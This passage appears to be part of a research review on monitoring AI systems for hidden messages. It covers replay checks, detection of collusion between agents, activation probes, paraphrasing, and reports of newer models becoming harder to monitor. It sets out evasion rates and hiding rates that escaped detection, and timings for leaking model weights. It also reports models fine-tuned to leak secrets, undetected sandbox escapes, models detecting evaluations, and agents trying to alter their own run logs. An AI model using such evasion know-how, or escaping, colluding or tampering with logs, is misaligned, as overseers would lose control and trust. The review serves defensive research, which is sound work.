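where *A* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The monitor sets λ, the size of the bet, using earlier responses only. Suppose *q* is 0.2 and λ is 2.5. A "yes" then triples the number and a "no" halves it. If honest responses give a "yes" 20 percent of the time, the average factor is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the number has no tendency to grow. If a sender raises the share to 60 percent, the number typically passes 200 after about 14 responses.

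The monitor averages the seven numbers and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. A gambler who starts with one dollar and never gets favorable odds has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 dollars. The same reasoning limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5 percent over the monitor's whole lifetime. Adding 0.5 percent for the chance that one of the estimates of *q* is too low raises the limit to 1 percent. The operator can check the evidence after every response without a stricter threshold.

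This guarantee holds only if conditions stay as they were during calibration. A change in the mix of prompts, the hardware or the software can raise the honest mismatch rate, and the operator then has to calibrate again. If the server was already compromised during calibration, the monitor would treat the sender's mismatches as normal.

### What the sequential monitor caught

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran the monitor on 1,000 streams per setting. Each stream consisted of 250 responses drawn at random from a test set. The monitor never raised an alarm on honest streams, and it caught every stream from a sender who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model.

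A sender that knows the seed is harder to catch because it can make its mismatches look more like honest ones. The table shows results for this sender. The last column is calculated from the hiding rate and the average response length.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Streams caught within 250 responses | Median response at alarm | Bits sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103 | 5.6% | 204 | About 940 |
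| Qwen3-32B | 0.0258 | 100% | 85 | About 990 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0474 | 100% | 30 | About 640 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0464 | 1.7% | 181 | About 2,700 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0304 | 0% | No alarm | About 2,100 by the end |

Even when the monitor caught every stream, the sender could typically have passed on five or more 128-bit keys before the alarm. A sender without the seed could also have sent about one key before the median alarm with the smallest model, and several with the larger models. The operator could still respond to the alarm by replacing the keys and shutting down the server.

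The difference between the two Qwen models comes from mismatches in their honest output. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1.65 percent of honest tokens failed to match, compared with 0.55 percent in Qwen3-32B, and more of the mismatches had wide margins. Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. A small rounding error might change which sub-networks a token passes through and so have a larger effect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues consider this plausible, but four models are too few to separate the effect of the design from other differences.

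Calibrating on more honest responses would probably improve detection. If honest responses give a "yes" half the time, 125 of them support an upper estimate of only about 64 percent, so a sender could raise the true rate by up to 14 percentage points without building up evidence. With 12,500 responses, the estimate would be between 51 and 52 percent. A sender might be able to hide more on a busy server, because the experiment processed one request at a time and avoided much of the noise such a server would add. The tested accomplice also needed the probabilities of the leading tokens along with the text. Some large providers don't supply these probabilities, and a sender could probably hide less without them.

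### How long a leak takes

A 128-bit key fits in about 15 responses of average length at 0.0304 bits per token, the rate that escaped detection. A provider that replayed only 1 response in 10,000 would have about a 0.15 percent chance of checking any of them. Rinberg and colleagues consider sampling at about that rate enough to guard against theft of the model's weights, because stealing them requires tampering with a huge number of responses. If 1 percent of all responses carry a payload, 460 random checks have a 99 percent chance of including at least one.

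The time needed to steal a one-terabyte model at the same rate depends on how much text the service writes. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT wrote about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 130 billion tokens. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would remain after replay, and that a cluster of 200,000 AI chips could in the worst case leak 40 megabits a second. These estimates imply an output of about 35 trillion tokens a day, far more than Altman's figure for ChatGPT.

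| Hidden bits per token | Tokens for a 128-bit key | Tokens for one terabyte | Time for one terabyte at 130 billion tokens a day | Time at 35 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no replay, for comparison) | 128 | 8 × 10¹² | 2 months | 6 hours |
| 0.1 | 1,280 | 8 × 10¹³ | 1.7 years | 2.3 days |
| 0.0304 | 4,200 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 5.5 years | 7.6 days |

These times assume that every response carries a payload and that an accomplice can collect them all. Even so, a very large service can't rely on a low rate per token to protect its weights. It also has to limit how much text any one customer can collect, or reduce the noise further.

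### Removing the noise

If the honest output were completely predictable, a single mismatch would prove that something had changed it. One way to make it predictable is to have the server add numbers in the same order however many requests it handles. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) puts the loss from one such method at about 20 percent of the server's output, although the Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little slowdown from its own version. Processing requests in fixed groups also works, but *LLM-42* describes the loss of speed as severe and proposes a way of scheduling the work instead.

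Cankaya argues that most operators don't need to remove the noise, because it is reproducible. With the same type of chip, software, number format and group size, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit. The only random results came from certain routines for compressed models, which add the parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. A server would therefore need to record only one extra number at each step, the number of requests it was processing together. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so the monitor wouldn't need identical hardware.

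Without such records, replay can flag an unusual but honest setup as tampering. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* compared models compressed to 4 bits with full-precision versions and found that the replay score wrongly flagged even honest compressed models. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject, also complicates replay. Some versions accept any draft token that is probable enough, which leaves a sender more choice unless the monitor replays the small model too.

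### Which senders replay can catch

Replay catches a server that sends something other than what the model computed, but not a model that hides a payload through its own computation. If training has taught an assistant to end its messages with "Many thanks" whenever a record contains a certain diagnosis, the verification server's copy will do the same and every token will match. Replay would catch the trained model organism MEC-LLM if the monitor ran MEC-LLM's output through the original model, but not if the monitor's copy included the added layers. For reasoning traces and messages between agents, a successful replay therefore rules out tampering after the model computed its scores, but it doesn't show what information the model encoded in the text.

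The monitor also needs access that outsiders usually lack. Karvonen and colleagues note that a provider can check its own traffic and that users can check models with public weights, but not closed ones. Even with public weights, users need the provider's seed and sampling method to check ordinary responses. They need neither at temperature zero, but a dishonest provider could behave well only on those requests.

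Cryptographic proofs could let outsiders check a response without seeing the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one for Llama-2-70B that an ordinary processor can verify in 46 seconds. Producing the proof for a single run took about 13.9 hours, even though it covered only 5 of the calculation's 163 parts.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a different arrangement for governments that don't trust each other. Devices on a data center's outgoing lines would record a fingerprint of all traffic, and an inspector could later demand that a secure facility replay any part of it. Replaying the text can't check message timing or the free fields in technical headers, so the devices would also randomize both.

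## Experiments with other detectors and with rewriting

Replay would miss a payload that the model itself wrote, so a monitor needs evidence beyond the single text to find one. It can compare many texts, read the model's internal calculations, or watch what a reader does with the text afterwards. It can also rewrite the text to destroy the payload instead of trying to detect it.

### Comparing many agents over many sessions

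Agents from different companies are starting to meet on shared platforms, where nobody can look inside anyone else's models. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector that uses only the agents' messages, tool calls and timing. One of its three test settings is an auction in which supplier agents bid for contracts over many rounds. Suppliers who want to take turns winning need to exchange only one to three bits per round, which a choice of phrase could carry. Each bid looks normal by itself, so the detector has to find a pattern across bids. It combines five measurements:

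- how much an agent's messages reveal about outcomes, such as who wins, across repeated runs
- how much the results depend on which agent is which, compared with the same data after shuffling the agents' names
- how far word frequencies depart from those of honest agents in the same setting
- the intervals between messages and between actions
- the order and content of tool calls

A classifier combines these measurements into one score. The monitor scores control episodes without collusion and sets the alarm so that at most 1 percent of honest episodes would trigger it, or 0.1 percent in a stricter version. The stricter version needs at least 999 control episodes, because a smaller set can't support a claim about a rate that low.

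The planned experiment tests this detector against colluders who revise their code up to eight times in response to it. The groups have 4, 8 or 16 agents, of which none, a quarter or half collude, and they meet for one, three or five sessions. The monitor sees all, half or a quarter of the traffic. The numbers in the August 2026 paper are placeholders showing the expected shape of the results. Ghanem has not yet reported any measurements, including the detection rate and the amount of output the detector needs.

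By a rough calculation, a perfect pattern takes little output to find. Suppose a supplier's choice between two phrases always matches whether its partner bids high. If honest agents would choose each phrase half the time, ten rounds would all match by chance once in 1,024 times. A monitor that tests 1,000 different pairings of phrase and outcome needs about 20 rounds to keep the chance that any pairing matches in every round by accident near 1 in 1,000. Colluders who share a key could conceal even a perfect pattern.

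Faint patterns take much longer. Ghanem applies Pinsker's inequality to a monitor that sees only a fraction ρ of the colluders' messages:

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + √(ρ*D*/2)

Here *D* is the relative entropy of all the colluders' messages together, in nats. If each round adds 0.005 nats, a monitor that sees every message needs at least 100 rounds before its detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by 50 percentage points. One that sees a quarter of the messages needs at least 400. An actual detector would need more rounds than these minimums.

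By the same bound, the gap can't exceed 22 points in a session of 20 such rounds, and a detector that starts afresh each session never does better. Pooling five sessions raises the limit to 50 points. Ghanem suggests linking sessions through stable agent identifiers, or running a sequential test across them, much as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues did for replay mismatches. Both fail if an agent can return under a new name.

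The paper also argues that below some rate of hidden bits per round, no outside detector can beat chance. The square-root law suggests that this threshold falls as the monitor sees more rounds, unless the colluders match honest behaviour exactly. Tools raise the threshold because they give colluders more choices over which to spread the same payload, and strict formats for tool arguments would lower it. (Ghanem writes that tools lower the threshold, which contradicts the paper's own definition of it.)

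Control episodes without collusion are harder to obtain on a real platform than in a simulated auction, where the researcher decides who colludes. If some of the platform's control episodes contain collusion, the monitor will set the alarm threshold too high. The controls also have to resemble the real auctions closely. Honest bids affect who wins, so some connection between messages and outcomes is normal, and the controls have to show how much.

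### Reading the model's activations

Someone who runs a model can also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as a private fact that the model has read. MEC-LLM was completely detectable from its output scores, and with a probe, the person running the model can look for similar evidence in the activations, which are computed before those scores.

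In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas fine-tuned open models from Meta and Mistral to leak a four-letter secret from the prompt. Each reply had 32 tokens, and each token carried one bit of a code for the secret. Four random letters contain only 18.8 bits, so the real payload was about 0.6 bits per token. Depending on the model and the code, between 9 and 78 percent of replies carried the secret without error.

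The researchers doubt that output statistics can expose such a model, because ordinary fine-tuning changes word frequencies too. They also calculate that a model could hide 10 bits per token while shifting its probabilities by only 0.026 nats, but this calculation is much too favorable to the sender. It assumes that the honest model gives a probability of 0.3 to some token in every one of the 1,024 groups the sender might need. At most three groups could meet that condition at once, so the calculation doesn't show that a sender can exceed the entropy ceiling.

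Westphal and colleagues trained two types of probe on 1,000 replies with different secrets, using prompts unlike those in the fine-tuning data. Bit probes predict each bit of the code, so the monitor must already know how the code works. Secret probes estimate the letters directly from the activations at all 32 positions, and the monitor only needs to know what kind of secret to look for.

The original and fine-tuned models both receive the secret in the prompt, so the evidence is how much better probes do on the fine-tuned model, not whether they find some trace of the secret. In the final layer, bit probes were right 95 to 100 percent of the time on most fine-tuned models and about 60 percent on the originals. Secret probes also did better on the fine-tuned models in every case, though by a smaller margin.

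A control experiment tested whether this evidence depends on the payload being readable. The researchers scrambled the code so that nobody could recover the secret from the text, even with the key. They tried two such codes and trained each model both by adjusting a small set of added weights (LoRA) and by adjusting all its weights. The table shows the accuracy of the bit probes.

| Model | Scrambled code | Original model | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
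|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Letters in standard computer code | 67% | 99% | 97% |
| Llama 8B | Letters coded from the model's own representations | 61% | 63% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | Letters in standard computer code | 64% | 99% | 72% |
| Ministral 8B | Letters coded from the model's own representations | 60% | 66% | 59% |

Bit probes clearly distinguished only three of the eight fine-tuned models from the originals. Secret probes did better, scoring higher on the fine-tuned model than on the original in every case except the fully fine-tuned Ministral. An undecodable payload can therefore leave a trace in the activations, but a bit probe will often miss it.

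Another check tested whether the probes were only detecting a crudely damaged model. Training purely to leak secrets had cut average scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests by 9 to 33 percentage points, which an operator would notice without a probe. When a quarter of the training examples were ordinary instructions, most models lost only 3 to 12 points. Bit probes still scored at least 96 percent in 15 of 16 such models.

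Each of these predictions uses a reply of 32 tokens, which is only a sentence or two. But the verdict is based on average accuracy over many replies with known secrets, so it applies to the model and not to any one sentence. A monitor using this method would give the suspect model made-up secrets, train a probe, and compare the result with the original model's.

The reported accuracies come from probes fitted to each fine-tuned model, so they don't measure whether a probe trained on one code would recognise another. A secret probe partly avoids this problem, because the monitor can fit a new one without knowing the code. But the monitor still has to guess which private facts the model might be leaking, because a probe trained on four-letter passwords wouldn't reveal a leaked diagnosis.

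The false alarm rate is also uncertain because the comparison was with the original models, whereas an operator would want a comparison with honestly fine-tuned ones. An assistant trained to route incident reports might have good reasons to represent details of the records more strongly than the original model does. Westphal and colleagues also warn that future training methods may evade linear probes.

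### Comparing what two readers gain

Anwar and colleagues look for the payload in its effects. A hidden message is useful only if it helps someone do something, and it should help the intended reader more than an equally able reader who lacks the code. They call the difference the steganographic gap. Let *U* be a reader's average score on some task, *R* the receiver and *S* the comparison reader, or "sentinel". Each reader's gain from the text is

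*I* = *U*(with the text) − *U*(without the text)

and the gap is

Δ = *I*(*R*) − *I*(*S*)

Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, 1 − *I*(*S*)/*I*(*R*), which is the share of the text's benefit that only the receiver gets. For example, if a reasoning trace raises the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 95 percent and the sentinel's from 50 to 60 percent, the gap is 35 points and the normalised gap is 0.78.

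None of these quantities involves a cover distribution, so the method works even against a perfectly undetectable payload. The gap's unit depends on how the task is scored. Scoring readers by the logarithm of the probability they give the right answer would measure the gap in bits, but Anwar and colleagues mostly use accuracy because probabilities are hard to compare between models.

Their clearest experiment used puzzles in which a model has to track a coin through a series of flips. They trained one model to reason in plain words, another to replace "heads" and "tails" with two code words, and a third to use those two code words and two more. Each model then had to answer immediately, either with no reasoning trace or with one written by itself or another model.

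| Writer and receiver | Sentinel | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses four code words | Knows none | 52 points | About 4 points | 0.92 |
| Uses four code words | Knows two of them | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |
| Uses two code words | Knows none | 50 points | About 15 points | 0.70 |
| Uses plain words | Uses plain words | 35 points | 34 points | 0.01 |

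Two sentinels each faced two unfamiliar code words, but the one that also knew two others gained much more than the one that knew none. The familiar words probably helped it work out the rest from context. When the researchers made a sentinel reason for longer about the traces, it identified the code words more often and the gap shrank. Longer reasoning works for simple substitutions, but it wouldn't break an encrypted payload.

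A few dozen puzzles are enough to detect a gap as large as 0.92. Small gaps require far more, because the calculation combines four accuracies, each with sampling error. If each accuracy comes from *n* separate tasks, the standard error of Δ is at most 1/√*n*, or 5 percentage points for 400 tasks. A payload that corrects the receiver's answer in only 1 task out of 100 produces a gap of about 1 point, and the monitor might need 40,000 tasks to distinguish it from zero. Like the probes, this method measures how a model generally behaves and can't show whether a particular reasoning step hides information.

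### Choosing the right task and the right reader

The result depends on the task the monitor gives the readers. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues enciphered the words in a set of reasoning traces but left the numbers alone. The gap was near zero when the readers had to solve the original mathematics problems, since the numbers were enough, but large when they had to say whether the trace contained a remark about being tested. A monitor that used only the first task would have passed the traces as harmless. Monitoring this way therefore requires a particular suspected use for the payload and correct answers to score against.

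The sentinel has to be as capable as the receiver, apart from not knowing the code. When a model with 3 billion parameters replaced one with 14 billion as the sentinel, the gap was negative for lightly enciphered traces. The weaker model could solve fewer problems unaided, so it had more to gain from reading the traces, and this outweighed the effect of the cipher. A weak sentinel can also cause false alarms, because the monitor will infer a code when the sentinel merely fails to follow a difficult argument.

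The gap may also depend on whether the sentinel is related to the sender. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write enciphered reasoning while planting a backdoor in a program, and asked other models to find the input that would trigger it. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed a smaller gap than those based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because they shared the writer's habits or because GPT-5 was less likely to help. A model related to the sender may be a good decoder, as Gemini was for Tailor and colleagues, but as a sentinel it may decode enough to make the gap look small.

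A gap of zero also doesn't mean nothing leaked. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In the training data, every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh one accepted, and the model learned to write negative summaries for English applicants and positive ones for Welsh applicants, without mentioning nationality. It reached about 90 percent accuracy, while the honest rule of comparing income with expenses gave 70 percent. But the untrained sentinel, reading the same summaries, did about as well, at 88 percent. Since any competent reader could pick up the tone, the researchers don't count it as steganography, but it would still be a problem for a bank that wanted to keep nationality out of its decisions.

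Finally, the monitor needs access to the receiver. This is easy with reasoning traces, because the writer is also the reader and the monitor can run it again on the same text. It is also manageable when two agents run on one company's servers. But when an agent sends data to a thief's website, the intended reader is a person the monitor can't test. Even an available receiver might do badly on purpose to hide its advantage, and the monitor would then measure a gap of zero.

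### Rewriting the text

An active monitor can have another model paraphrase each message before the receiver reads it. If the payload is encoded in the choice between "soon" and "promptly", the paraphraser's own choice of word destroys it, whether or not the monitor has detected it. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt found that, under the right conditions, even the best codes they tried conveyed no more than about 3 bits per kilobyte of text after paraphrasing. A kilobyte is about 170 English words, so a 128-bit key would need about 7,000 words, but a signal to "defect now" would still fit in a paragraph. Paraphrasing was just as effective against MEC-LLM, whose receiver could then only guess at the hidden message.

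Those codes relied on wording. A paraphraser is supposed to preserve meaning, so it will also preserve a payload carried by the meaning. An agent that picks one of several equally good repair plans can encode information in its choice, and every accurate paraphrase will pass it on. A payload in the ideas of a reasoning trace, like the one bit per step that Zhou and May reported, will survive in the same way. In the loan experiment, the signal would have survived a paraphraser that preserved the tone of each summary. A paraphraser that made the tone neutral might also have removed honest judgements about the applicants. *Hidden in Plain Text* had already found in 2024 that some hidden messages between models survive paraphrasing.

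Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to paraphrase the coin-puzzle traces, rewarding it for a small steganographic gap and penalising it whenever the receiver's answer changed. This model almost closed the gap, but a paraphraser trained without the reward for a small gap did not.

The trained paraphraser left the receiver's gain intact and raised the sentinel's, so it was translating the code into plain language. For monitoring reasoning, this is better than deleting the code, because the model can still use its reasoning and the monitor can now follow it. It would not stop theft, because the thief could read the translation too. The method also required many traces from the sender and a task with known answers, and the code had only four words.

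How much is lost by rewriting a text depends on what the text is for. In the coin puzzles, the receiver lost almost nothing. Roger's test with Claude 3.7 also suggested that paraphrasing loses little, but Anwar and colleagues think that test is hard to interpret whatever its result. A paraphraser may keep a hidden code or drop a legitimate step, and a model trained on the original traces may fail to learn a code that the model that wrote them could use.

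Changing one character in an order number, a line of code or a web address can break it, so a paraphraser has to copy exactly the random-looking strings that hold the most bits. Tracing where those strings came from is a better defense against information hidden in them. For routine messages, the fixed forms of Pandey and colleagues limit hidden information more than paraphrasing does, because they also remove the choice among meanings. Rewriting everything with a model as large as the agent would roughly double the text the operator has to generate, and the operator would have to trust the rewriter not to add its own payload.

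### Reading the reasoning of newer models

All these methods supplement the cheapest one, which is to have another model read the agent's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. The decline that Taylor and colleagues found is also the subject of *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on its pre-release tests of new models.

凤凰网's account of the report describes a test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The Mythos model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so about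 16 percent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

The test didn't involve hidden messages, but it bears on how much a monitor loses when it can't read or rely on the reasoning. Models also react to being watched. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. A model that suspects a test is well placed to hide its advantage as a receiver, which would undermine the steganographic gap. According to the same account, OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they know about a monitor. Shorter reasoning leaves less room for a payload but also gives the monitor less to read.

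Google DeepMind likewise acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. OpenAI also reported that some of its agents had tried to alter the records of their own runs, although the agents reasoned about this openly. The evaluator METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. Such attempts matter for payloads because replay and identifier tracing both depend on logs that the agent can't change.

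None of this is evidence that models are already hiding messages in their reasoning. OpenAI found no sign in GPT-6 Astra of reasoning concealed in ordinary or unrelated text. That is reassuring about crude codes but weaker evidence about subtle ones, since even a program that knew the hidden phrases missed hundreds of them at first in Tailor and colleagues' test. OpenAI also concluded, mostly from tests that told the model to evade a monitor, that it could do so under adversarial conditions, but that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out, but its researchers see no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.
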